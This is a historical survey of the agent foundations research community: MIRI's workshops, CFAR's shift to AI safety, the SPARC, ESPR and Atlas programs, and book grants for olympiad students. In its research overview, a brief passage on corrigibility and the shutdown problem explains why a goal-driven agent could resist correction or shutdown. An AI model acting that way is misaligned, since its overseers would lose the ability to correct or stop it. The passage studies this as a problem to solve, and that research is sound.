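# Forums, workshops and fellowships that built the agent foundations community

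## Agent foundations research and its few researchers in 2013

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an agent should reason, decide and keep its goals. The people who work on it hope the answers will help make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. An "agent" is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a future AI system, or an idealized reasoner that exists only in a proof. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began the research. In 2013 its staff still called it "Friendly AI research". In July 2016 MIRI added the phrase "agent foundations" to the title of the technical agenda it had released at the end of 2014, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

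Between about 2012 and 2026, a research community formed around agent foundations through forums, workshops, summer programs and fellowships. It was tiny at the end of 2013, when MIRI had one full-time researcher, a few dozen people had attended a workshop, and most discussion took place on a private email list and a blog.

### What the research asks

A robot deciding tonight whether to book a charging slot for tomorrow has to predict its own choice, because the booking is worth its price only if the robot will choose to go there in the morning. The robot cannot treat that choice as separate from its prediction, the way a weather forecaster can treat the weather, and this causes several problems.

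Decision theory studies what makes an action the best one available. The obvious method is to list the possible actions, work out what would happen after each, and take the one with the best result. But the robot runs a deterministic program, so it will take only one of those actions, and the method requires working out what would happen if it took the others. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the agenda mentioned above, that no satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals existed. In their example, a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player in this game does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The copies cannot physically affect each other, so standard causal reasoning holds the opponent's move fixed and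 recommends defection. Yet identical programs must make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are joint cooperation and joint defection, and joint cooperation is better for both. It is harder to say what the program's choice implies about the opponent's move when the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or matches the program's choices only 98% of the time.

Logical uncertainty is doubt about things that already follow from what one knows. A robot may have its own code and still not know what it will do tomorrow, because it has not done the computation. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory handles a reasoner who does not know which machine is in the box, but it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows which chute the ball will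 come out of. No real reasoner has enough computing power to work that out for every machine.

Self-trust, which MIRI's papers call Vingean reflection after the writer Vernor Vinge, concerns a system that must rely on a smarter successor. Suppose the robot will install better software overnight. It cannot work out every choice the new version will make, because if it could, the new version would be no smarter. It needs a general argument, roughly that the successor reasons the same way and that this way of reasoning is sound. Mathematical logic blocks the simplest form of this argument. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem adds that a system which proves "if I can prove S, then S is true" can already prove S, so a system that trusted all its own proofs would prove every statement,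 including false ones. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

A corrigible agent lets its makers correct it or shut it down. An agent with a goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal, because the original goal will probably be achieved less well afterwards. MIRI's toy version of this problem, the shutdown problem, is to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, but neither presses the button itself nor stops others from pressing it. The agenda also covers how an agent should model a world that contains it and how a machine might learn human values.

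### MIRI, LessWrong and CFAR

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He was its only researcher until 2004, and by 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, above all an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In early 2013 the institute took its present name and, having handed the conference to Singularity University, turned to mathematics. MIRI (2013) explained that it did so partly because more prestigious institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to publicize the dangers of AI and could do so with more authority. It also expected mathematicians to take up a clearly stated problem whether or not they worried about AI. As some evidence of this, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on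 a draft result within hours of its being posted on MIRI's blog.

LessWrong is a group blog about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded in the late 2000s. His long series of essays on rationality, known as the Sequences, drew many of its readers, and a good part of the later research community started out as readers of the site. MIRI ran LessWrong in 2013.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops. MIRI did such training itself until 2012, when it spun the work out into CFAR. In an October 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky said that MIRI would hold research workshops and, as far as it could, leave the growth of the community to CFAR (transcript in MIRI 2014).

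### The position at the end of 2013

In the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, counted five full-time staff, of whom four did operations and one, Yudkowsky, did research. Two more researchers, both of whom MIRI had met at its workshops, were due to join in 2014. In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, Nate Soares recalled that he, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein were MIRI's only full-time researchers when they drafted the agenda.

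In March 2010 MIRI held a workshop on decision theory with Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Stuart Armstrong, Gary Drescher, Anna Salamon and about a dozen others, which led to a private mailing list. Muehlhauser credited the list with much of the later progress on new decision theories, mostly by people whom MIRI did not employ. One such theory was updateless decision theory, which Dai had proposed in 2009. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* explains in its glossary that an agent following this theory does what it would have committed itself to before making any observations. Members of the list were later among the first users of the public forum that MIRI opened to outside contributors in 2015.

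In April 2010 Drescher posted a problem called "agent simulates predictor" to the private list. It concerns an agent that can work out what someone has predicted about its behavior. Because the list was private, outsiders could not read about the problem until May 2011, when another member, Vladimir Slepnev, published it, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*.

LessWrong was the open alternative, where research appeared as blog posts. Dai set out the idea behind his theory in one of them, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. One example is precise. Dai wrote out an urn and the draws from it as a short Python program, and the agent has preferences about what happens in that program. But the agent chooses by consulting a "mathematical intuition module", which estimates how likely one output of a program makes another, and the post describes this module only loosely. Specifying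 how it should work would solve much of the problem of logical uncertainty.

The third center of activity was a series of research workshops. MIRI first tried one in November 2012, when four people met for a week and developed a new way to define truth in a probabilistic logic. Five more followed in 2013.

| Workshop | Length | Participants | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2012 | one week | 4 | probabilistic logic |
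| April 2013 | three weeks | 12, of whom 5 stayed throughout | as many open problems as possible |
| July 2013 | one week | 8 | logical uncertainty, self-trust |
| September 2013 | one week | 11 | decision theory |
| November 2013, Oxford | one week | 11 | logical uncertainty, self-trust |
| December 2013 | one week | 13 | logical uncertainty, self-trust |

Each workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials on the open problems, and then the participants worked on them together. MIRI wanted to find people to hire, introduce more researchers to the problems and make progress on them. In its plan for 2013, MIRI estimated that a small workshop would cost about $5,000 and described the series as a cheap way to test how such research gets done before committing to salaries. In May 2014 it held a seventh workshop, a nine-day event for people who had attended earlier ones (MIRI, 2014). Many later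 events in the community also began with tutorials, followed by joint work in a small group.

Thirty-five researchers took part in 2013, and seven more people came for a first day only. Fifteen of the 35 had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics. Three held faculty posts. Almost all were under 30 and had published little. Muehlhauser counted this as a weakness because older researchers would have known more of the related results and more about writing for peer review. MIRI put an application form online in June and received 227 serious applications through it by the end of the year. It judged 60 promising, and 23 of those applicants attended. MIRI had had little or no earlier contact with about half of the 23, so the form brought in roughly a dozen new people, a large number for a field of this size.

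It is less clear what attendees did afterwards. First-time attendees rated how happy they were to have come at a median of 8.5 out of 10, but that measures how much they enjoyed the week. Muehlhauser wrote that the workshops had led to less independent work than he had hoped.

### Why the universities did not take it on

Academics had done some work on these questions. Muehlhauser reported that he could find earlier work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described. Game theorists and computer scientists had studied cooperation between players who know each other's programs. Engineers had studied "adjustable autonomy", which bears on corrigibility, and logicians had been assigning probabilities to sentences since the 1950s. But this work was scattered across philosophy, logic, economics and computer science, and no journal, department or doctoral track treated the questions as one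 subject. That was partly why MIRI had picked them. Soares and Fallenstein restricted their agenda to "uncrowded" problems. They thought program verification was crucial but left it out, mainly because an active community was already studying it.

The state of the work also made it harder to recruit researchers. MIRI's plan for 2013 separated "math problems", such as the Löbian obstacle, from "philosophy problems", such as how to extrapolate human values, which nobody yet knew how to state precisely. Much of what MIRI cared about fell between the two. The strong researchers Muehlhauser approached most often complained that the work was too informal, or not explained well enough to be worth the effort of reading.

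Some researchers understood the research well enough and doubted that it mattered. In a conversation published by MIRI (2014), Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, told Muehlhauser that he did not know how to convince AI researchers that decision theory was relevant, because he did not think it likely to be. He advised starting with the safety of ordinary autonomous systems and working up to harder cases. Muehlhauser was open to this, but he had seen at the workshops that people choose different pieces of a problem when they are writing for a mathematics journal, and that they can work for a long time very close to the question that matters for AI without producing anything that helps answer it.

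The two of them had already argued about academia in October 2013, together with Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Steinhardt and Amodei thought it was enough to describe a problem in plain English, since academics are trained to formalize problems once they understand them. Yudkowsky thought that MIRI would have to solve half of a problem, or even 80% of it, before it could hand the problem to anyone else. The workshops spent so much time on the Löbian obstacle because of this view. Yudkowsky said at the meeting that the obstacle might never arise in a real AI system, and that he valued it because it was defined clearly enough for other people to start working on it.

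Karnofsky objected that the problem was far too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained, and wanted MIRI to aim for a decentralized academic field like string theory. Yudkowsky replied that he could not picture a world in which everyone knew how to build a safe AI and nobody had built an unsafe one five years earlier. Muehlhauser added that part of the disagreement was whether researchers should work on most of the problem in public, since the same knowledge might help someone build a dangerous system. The participants did not settle these disagreements. On present evidence, Steinhardt and Amodei seem too hopeful about the particular problems MIRI had chosen, since few academics had taken them up, though MIRI had not yet tried very hard to write for academics.

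Even inside the group, researchers were slow to write up their results. Yudkowsky had worked out his own decision theory by about 2005 but did not write it up in much detail until 2009 and 2010. Muehlhauser had the impression that MIRI made about as much research public in 2013 as in all the years from 2000 to 2012 together. Counting unpublished work, he thought that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those earlier years than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013. Writing one paper on self-trust took about two months of researchers' time, after which MIRI tried having Yudkowsky explain a problem informally in a Facebook group while others turned what he wrote into LessWrong posts. Participants in the December workshop wrote up seven short results during the week and in the days just after it, in what *Results from MIRI's December workshop* calls "quick and somewhat dirty form", because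 earlier results had taken so long to become available even as drafts.

Anyone who wanted agent foundations to grow had to find people who could do the work and cared about its purpose. No degree program produced such people, and most of the likely candidates were students. Anyone building the field also had to give these people somewhere to publish unfinished mathematics, where readers who knew the problems could correct it and newcomers could find it.

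## The Center for Applied Rationality and its turn to AI safety, 2012 to 2016

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) grew out of an effort MIRI began in 2011 to help people think more clearly about AI. Yudkowsky had found that people often reasoned badly about the risks of AI or dismissed them. That year Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to work out what to do about it. Jennifer Kahn told this story in the New York Times in 2016, and Rice and Naik quote it in *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*.

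CFAR's founders did not all agree on whether it should teach good reasoning as something useful for any goal or prepare people to work on AI safety. CFAR did not put AI safety at the center of its public mission until December 2016.

### From minicamps to a separate nonprofit

A one-week "minicamp" took place in May and June 2011, and a longer "boot camp" ran through that summer. Three more minicamps followed in 2012, two over weekends and one lasting a week. Salamon later said that CFAR was still legally part of MIRI when it ran the 2012 minicamps, and that they included a class or two on AI safety.

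A separate corporation had existed on paper since July 2011, when it was incorporated as the Feynman Foundation. People called the project the "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org" until MIRI announced the name Center for Applied Rationality in May 2012. The corporation legally adopted that name in July.

CFAR names Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as its founders. Galef and Salamon describe its origins differently. Galef writes in *about me* that in late 2011 she heard that friends of friends in Berkeley had secured funding for a nonprofit that would work out how to improve human rationality, and that they invited her to move there and help found it. Salamon writes in *What's going on at CFAR?* that she worked on CFAR from 2012 to 2020, at first at Yudkowsky's suggestion, so that people working on AI risk could have a community in which they felt less alienated.

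CFAR stayed close to MIRI after the separation. In a comment on Salamon's *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (2016), a participant in CFAR's May 2016 workshop mentioned that the two shared staff and office space. MIRI paid CFAR to run a summer program for prospective researchers in 2015. CFAR also asked for donations each year on LessWrong, so the two presumably shared many donors.

Some of CFAR's alumni later started other organizations concerned with AI. A commenter on Salamon's *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* (2016) wrote that the physicist Max Tegmark and the investor Jaan Tallinn both attended workshops and then, with a few other alumni, helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. They also helped organize its conference in Puerto Rico, which the commenter thought had more or less brought Elon Musk to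 the cause. Musk pledged $10 million to AI safety. In July 2015 FLI recommended $111,757 for CFAR to run a workshop for 45 promising AI students. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to CFAR, since people who sign up for a workshop run by MIRI's neighbors may already share some of MIRI's worries.

CFAR was small. It ran seven main workshops in 2013, nine in 2014 and four in 2015. Its basic costs in 2015 were about $40,000 a month. Donations covered a little over half, and workshop fees and MIRI's payment for the summer program covered the rest. At the end of 2015 its managers hoped to add about 1,000 alumni during 2016, but they fell far short. In July 2017 CFAR's website listed 909 workshop alumni in total.

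### What CFAR taught, and how it was meant to help research

A main workshop had about 25 people in the early years and about 32 later. Volunteers contributed some of the material. In March 2012 the organizers offered prizes to LessWrong readers for exercises that taught cognitive skills, starting with the habit of checking whether an action makes sense given its consequences.

Salamon wanted the curriculum to include Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose a researcher thinks a conjecture has a one in five chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. She tests a special case that would certainly hold if the conjecture were true and would hold half the time if it were false. Success is twice as likely if the conjecture is true, so it doubles the odds to 2 to 4, a probability of one third. Success on a second, independent test of the same kind raises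 the probability to only one half, though two successes in a row may feel like near-certainty. Salamon later said she thought people needed Bayes, or would at least find it helpful, to follow the argument that AI is dangerous. One reader disagreed, having accepted the argument about fifteen years earlier after reading a short story, without knowing any Bayesian reasoning.

Double crux is a procedure for two people who disagree. Each looks for a belief that would change their mind if it turned out to be false. Then they look for one such belief that matters to both of them, in opposite directions. Suppose one organizer wants a summer program to admit only mathematicians and another wants to admit programmers too. The first may find that he would change his mind if programmers could learn the necessary logic in three weeks, and the second that she would change hers if they could not. They can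 then test this on a few programmers. In agent foundations, where people often disagree about whether a problem is worth working on at all, this method could save a lot of argument, provided that the disagreement rests on something they can check.

In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon called CFAR's approach "Brier boosting", after the Brier score used in forecasting. CFAR would teach people to think more accurately and leave the conclusions to them, in contrast to "signal boosting", or spreading one's own opinions. The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability as the squared difference between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance of rain gets 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry, and lower is better.

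The name annoyed some of the mathematicians who read it. Jonah Sinick pointed out that boosting a Brier score makes it worse. His more serious complaint was that the Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If four people give an event chances of 50%, 40%, 1% and 0.0001%, and it happens, their scores are 0.25, 0.36, about 0.98 and almost exactly 1. The first two forecasters differ by 0.11 and the last two by only 0.02, though one of the last two thought the event 10,000 times less likely than the other did. A logarithmic score, based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates the first pair by about 0.2 and the second by about 9. This matters when estimating the risk of a rare catastrophe, where a great deal can depend on whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million.

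Salamon argued that people in AI safety should be taught such skills because making AI safe is a research problem and nobody yet had opinions worth copying. Persuading more people to repeat CFAR's views would therefore do little good. Several commenters on her posts disagreed about whether general thinking skills help researchers. One reported learning a lot of mathematics through raw intelligence and pushy teachers, without ever asking where to direct his or her curiosity. Another replied that the evidence showed that knowledge of a field matters far more than general skills, and that CFAR and MIRI would do better to bring AI experts and philosophers together in one project.

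A third commenter described a team that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together to write a textbook on judgment and decision-making. Its members guessed that a draft would take about two years. Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done, and learned that about 40% had never finished and none had finished in under seven years. They carried on anyway, and the book took eight years. The commenter took this to show that experts often fail to use what they know, so researchers could benefit from training. Someone else pointed out that the story also counts against the training, because Kahneman had helped to discover the mistake his team was making.

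### What CFAR measured

When CFAR asked workshop participants whether they were glad they had come, the median answer was 9 or 10 out of 10. Like the ratings at MIRI's research workshops, these scores measure only satisfaction.

To see which effects lasted, CFAR carried out a longitudinal study of participants in its workshops between February 2014 and April 2015, following the same people over time. Such a study cannot show that the workshops caused any changes it finds unless it also follows similar people who did not attend. People who pay for such a course may be about to change something in their lives anyway.

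CFAR tried again in 2015, this time by scoring participants' "strategic usefulness" before and after a workshop. Its staff dropped the score, which they found unwieldy and awkward to use on people they knew, and turned their attention to the summer program for MIRI. A LessWrong reader pointed out that one would expect the same outcome if the scores had been disappointing. The staff apologized for their wording and rewrote the passage.

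In July 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years while expressing doubts about its management. It had seen only limited improvement over the previous two years, with the possible exception of the 2015 summer program, the activity aimed most directly at AI safety. It understood that the program had been fairly successful at finding staff for MIRI. In January 2017 CFAR published case studies of its impact, which dealt entirely with its effects on existential risk, the danger that humanity will die out or permanently lose its future.

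### The change of focus in December 2016

On 3 December 2016 Salamon announced a new mission for CFAR, which she compared to the reorganization of MIRI under Muehlhauser. She wrote that CFAR cared a great deal about AI safety and believed that poor thinking held the field back more than a shortage of supporters did. CFAR would concentrate on people in AI research, people in effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good) who were choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" willing to work on how to think well about confusing subjects. According to a footnote, "we believe" described how CFAR would act as an organization, and individual staff could disagree.

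Nine days later Salamon published a second post in response to objections people had raised with her. Several of them wanted CFAR to stay "cause-neutral", favoring no particular cause, because they thought AI safety extremely important and a neutral school could attract people whom an open focus on AI would put off. The participant in the May 2016 workshop was one such person. He or she had come partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, was skeptical of much of MIRI's work, and was uncomfortable about being associated with AI safety, which he or she described in the comment as having "a huge image problem".

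A lawyer who had attended a 2011 minicamp worried that if CFAR officially held that AI risk was the most important cause, and its staff worked and socialized mostly with people who agreed, they would be tempted to discover and teach only the ways of reasoning that led to that conclusion. The lawyer thought they would also have trouble noticing this, because progress on AI risk is so hard to measure, whereas anyone can track global warming by looking at the temperature. The lawyer was happy for CFAR to run seminars for AI researchers, and even to spend half its effort on them, but thought that going from half to all would increase the danger from AI by cutting CFAR off from people who think differently. The lawyer planned to stop donating. Another donor, who had long suspected CFAR of favoring certain causes, had already stopped.

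One commenter answered that openness had a practical benefit. If everyone in a group is committed to AI safety, and they all know this about each other and know that the others know it, they can make plans that depend on one another. This is harder when the organization presents itself as neutral. This is a reasonable argument for having such a group, but a weaker one for making CFAR that group. A commenter who supported AI safety work suggested leaving CFAR as it was and founding a new organization, much as the Open Philanthropy Project had split off from GiveWell.

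Salamon doubted that there was enough money or staff for two organizations. In *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* she set out what CFAR would keep from when it was cause-neutral. Its teachers would give students all the information they wanted, including information the staff considered misleading, and would introduce them to skilled thinkers of any opinion. They would also avoid anything that "would work less well if the algorithm behind it were known". But CFAR was too small to serve every use of rationality equally. She had written in the first post that the ordinary workshops would continue, partly because CFAR valued an independent community of people interested in rationality and partly because it needed the income.

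Judging by the next year, the critics who feared that CFAR would abandon the general public were too pessimistic. Rice and Naik count eight workshops in 2017, twice as many as in 2015, and only one was for MIRI's researchers. CFAR's 2017 fundraiser brought in $759,829, slightly more than its target, so losing some cause-neutral donors did not ruin it. The lawyer's worry about what CFAR would teach is harder to check with workshop counts and fundraising totals.

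Salamon had trouble putting the new mission into words. A reader of *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* found it full of jargon. She had added a note to the first post saying that CFAR's aim was "explicitly AI Safety", but deleted it after a commenter objected to the framing. Later that month, in a discussion of Zolayvar's *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (2016), she proposed "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and admitted she had not worked out how to say it clearly. Galef, president until then according to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, stepped down at the end of the year, and Salamon took her place. Galef then ran a small project, at first under CFAR, that arranged double crux conversations and took no position on AI. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), the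 staff were still discussing whether CFAR should have a less general name.

### What participants could have known

In her second post, Salamon admitted to past mistakes, especially toward Smith and Galef, who had joined in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral organization. She blamed poor planning and denied any strategic deceit. Some years later, a critic asked how open CFAR had been about mixing rationality training with the promotion of AI safety. She answered that both the mixture and CFAR's openness about it had varied from year to year.

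The invitation to the first minicamp in 2011 had "Existential Risk" in its title. Salamon's invitation to the 2012 minicamps advertised only "Rationality and Awesomeness", although those events still included some teaching on AI safety. After that, by her account, CFAR more or less dropped the subject from its official material. It remained a substantial motive for her, though she thought Galef and some others did not share it. It led her to try to keep control of the organization and influenced what she wanted in the curriculum and whom she admitted. From 2015 CFAR ran specialized programs openly labeled as being about AI safety, but left the subject out of its main workshops. AI safety became part of CFAR's public mission in late 2016.

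Between 2013 and 2016, CFAR's origins at MIRI were public, and from 2014 so was the part Yudkowsky expected it to play in building the community. In January 2016 the New York Times reported that Salamon had started on this work because people reasoned badly about AI risk. The participant in the May 2016 workshop knew about the shared staff and offices and still came, remarking that CFAR was separate from MIRI "or at least pretends to be". But applicants could not see that AI safety played a part in admissions. By the standard Salamon set in December 2016, that was a fault, since at least one participant had come partly because CFAR seemed to be a separate organization with a purpose of its own.

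## Summer programs for mathematically gifted teenagers

CFAR's main workshops were for adults, but in the summer of 2012, weeks after adopting its name, it helped start the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a free camp for secondary-school students. SPARC has run every year since and became the model for similar programs in Europe and California.

Davey (2018), in *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders*, names five founders of SPARC. Salamon and Critch also co-founded CFAR. Paul Christiano, at Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt, at Stanford, were doctoral students in computer science who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students. Yan Zhang, a mathematician who had also competed in the IMO, became SPARC's director. The founders had different views on AI research. As a graduate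 student, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that decision theory was probably not relevant to AI, while Salamon had worked at MIRI and Critch later became a research fellow there.

### Whom SPARC admitted and what it taught

SPARC lasted one week in 2012 and about twelve days in most later years, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. It took 30 to 35 students each summer. In *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, Critch asked for help with the second session and described the camp as being for students with top national rankings in mathematics competitions. By 2018 most students had won mathematics or computing olympiads. The organizers also tried admitting some strong writers and original thinkers, and Zhang thought these students brought something the olympiad winners lacked.

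SPARC was easy to apply to. Evan Chen, a student there in 2013 and 2014 and a counselor in 2015, wrote in *Things SPARC* that the camp covered room and board and asked for no letters of recommendation. He estimated that he had learned about a quarter of the life skills he regularly used at SPARC. The camp looked like a mathematics or computing camp, he wrote, but the instructors wanted to teach things that students could apply in their own lives.

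The curriculum was based on the view that a student who has already won an olympiad gains little from one more mathematics class. Zhang usually concluded that such a student would benefit most from learning social skills or how to have a productive argument. He taught classes on both and sometimes led improvisation games. A Dropbox engineer gave a talk on the mistakes that mathematically minded people make when they move on to other things. In 2017 the organizers made half the classes optional, but students still filled them. The founders also came to think that conversations after class often helped students more than the classes did, so they scheduled one-to-one meetings and group discussions.

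AI was a modest part of the program. SPARC held just over ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk in 2016 and 2017 combined. Steinhardt taught machine learning and the software library TensorFlow, Christiano gave a class called "Irresponsible Futurism", and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, taught optimization. None of the class titles Davey lists refers to decision theory, logical uncertainty or any other problem on MIRI's agenda. The main topic SPARC's classes shared with agent foundations was Bayes' theorem, which is useful in almost any field.

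People close to SPARC have described its purpose in different ways. A former student wrote in *SPARC applications are now live* that people around CFAR had started it to interest mathematics students in effective altruism and in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The focus had since widened. Zhang told Davey that the official aim was to produce future leaders in any field, including medicine and law. Steinhardt's 2015 funding request fits the former student's account better. In its abstract, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition*, he argued that AI was more likely to be safe if the next generation of AI researchers was thoughtful and safety-conscious, and proposed the camp as a way to bring that about. But he was writing to a funder of AI safety research, so he had reason to stress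 that side of the program. The institute recommended a grant of $88,050.

### Who paid for it

SPARC spent about $90,000 in 2015, or roughly $3,000 per student. Costs were low because the instructors were volunteers. Only Salamon was paid for running it, and CFAR was her main job.

Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended a two-year grant of $304,000 to SPARC to pay for alumni events, students' travel and half the cost of a full-time logistics manager, with CFAR paying the other half. Open Philanthropy's staff thought highly of several instructors and considered the students unusually talented. They hoped that some students would become more aware of effective altruism and the risks from advanced AI. They also wanted Steinhardt and Christiano to stop spending time on logistics. The $3,000 figure therefore leaves out weeks of work by people who could have been doing AI research.

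Open Philanthropy's staff admitted that they could not easily assess the program's impact, because SPARC was only a few years old and its students were still at school. Their main reservation was that CFAR, whose management they did not entirely trust, would manage the new employee. Open Philanthropy nevertheless recommended another $560,000 over two years in January 2018, and its *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2022) records a further $700,000 over two years. The three grants total about $1.56 million.

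SPARC has since become its own registered nonprofit. In *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026*, an appeal on the charity fundraising site Manifund, its organizers say the camp now lasts ten days, takes about 30 students and costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year. Sponsors in quantitative trading had provided $120,000, and the organizers did not want to depend on them alone. People who have worked at MATS and BlueDot, two organizations that train newcomers to AI safety, teach the AI safety classes. The organizers say students arrive interested in consciousness, policy and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

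### ESPR and the Atlas Fellowship

The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) began as a CFAR project modeled partly on SPARC. In May 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $340,000 over two years for it. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — European Summer Program on Rationality* describes a two-week workshop for about 40 mathematically gifted students aged 16 to 19, with a curriculum drawn mostly from science and mathematics. Davey calls ESPR "explicitly focused on AI risk", but Open Philanthropy's description does not mention AI, so he may have overstated this focus. In 2019 ESPR separated from CFAR under Jan Kulveit. Open Philanthropy then recommended another $510,000, according to a copy of its grant notice in Longterm Wiki's *European Summer Program on Rationality*.

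Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and a third founder started the Atlas Fellowship in 2022. Its launch announcement, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, offered about 100 students aged 14 to 19 a summer program and a $50,000 scholarship each. Open Philanthropy gave it $5 million and later added $1.8 million. EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* records another $5 million from the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. Together, these grants were more than seven times what Open Philanthropy had given SPARC.

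SPARC relied heavily on olympiad results to find students, while the Atlas Fellowship (2023) asked applicants to solve puzzles, write short answers to odd questions and sit for interviews. In one puzzle, Aisha is analyzing Brett's genes, Brett is analyzing Carmen's, and Carmen is analyzing Darius's. Brett has gene A, Aisha and Darius do not, and nobody knows whether Carmen does. Is anyone who has the gene analyzing someone who lacks it? The answer is yes, although there may seem to be too little information to tell. If Carmen has the gene, she is analyzing Darius, who lacks it. If she lacks it, Brett, who has it, is analyzing her.

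In its first year Atlas ran five sessions for 111 students from 18 countries. A former SPARC student whom Atlas had rejected questioned the expense in a forum post, *Atlas Fellowship*. The writer estimated that each fellow cost $80,000 to $90,000, and asked why Atlas needed such large scholarships when SPARC and ESPR already attracted very able students without them. One commenter replied that $50,000 would let a young person do early research instead of taking a dull job. Another pointed out that Atlas restricted the money to academic expenses, which made it much less useful for that. For the second year Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000.

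Atlas closed in November 2023. Vollmer gave three reasons in his closing letter: funders were no longer likely to support the growth he had planned, the program had done less than he had hoped to help students take on ambitious projects, and, with AI advancing quickly, he and other staff thought they could do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

### A novel for olympiad contestants

A much cheaper idea was to give mathematically gifted teenagers a book. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a long novel by Yudkowsky, published free online, in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. In 2019 Mikhail Yagudin of EA Russia, an effective altruism group, asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $28,000 to give printed copies to contestants at that year's European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and at the 2020 IMO in Saint Petersburg. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) explains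 that its managers recommended the grant, but a private donor funded the project before the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's grants, had decided.

Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the recommendation, argued that a substantial number of the community's best people had come to it through the novel. Its characters form hypotheses, test them with predictions and give up those that fail, and readers can work out much of the plot in advance by doing the same. He thought olympiad contestants were a good audience because they had not yet made choices such as where to go to university. He considered the team the weakest part of the case because he did not know Yagudin.

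The grant drew a long public argument. One critic calculated that the books cost about $43 each and objected that nobody had shown this to be a good way to spend money meant for the long-term future. The critic argued that cheaper books explained effective altruism directly, if the aim was to bring contestants into it, and doubted that olympiad winners needed help with reasoning. Habryka answered that he wanted the contestants to think better and to consider the long-term future, and that he would have thought it wrong to try to recruit people of that age into a movement. The olympiads' organizers had also read the novel and liked it, so they were willing to give it as a prize, which he did not expect of a book about effective altruism.

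Habryka's answer is convincing about his own motives, but Yagudin's were a little different. Yagudin shared the worry that the novel said too little about effective altruism, and hoped to make up for it with a leaflet, SPARC and ESPR. He planned for the book to be a first step toward a community.

### Whether early contact produced researchers

The argument for all these programs is that a few people make most of the important discoveries, olympiad results help identify them early, and a teenager's plans are still easy to change, so a small influence at 17 could matter a great deal ten years later.

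The delay makes this hard to test. A 17-year-old at the first SPARC would have finished an undergraduate degree around 2017 and a doctorate around 2022. When Davey interviewed Zhang in 2018, Zhang mentioned some alumni who had founded AlphaSheets, which made spreadsheets for finance, and others who ran a shared house for programmers. He said he did not yet know what the rest would become. By 2026 the organizers could report that alumni had founded valuable companies and published notable research, but they did not specify the field. An Atlas fellow from Singapore credited the program with inspiring him to help draft a proposal for an international agency to verify AI systems. These accounts include no named former student who took up agent foundations.

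The clearest account from someone who entered AI safety is about the novel. A separate Russian project began sending copies to winners of several olympiads in December 2022, and in a discussion of that project an IMO medalist wrote that reading the book ten years earlier was part of what led them into the field. Another IMO medalist disagreed that science olympiad medalists were an especially useful audience. The project's organizer had contact details for 1,500 students and former students but no time to follow up with them. The only message anyone had sent them was an email about Atlas, which led a couple of recipients to become fellows.

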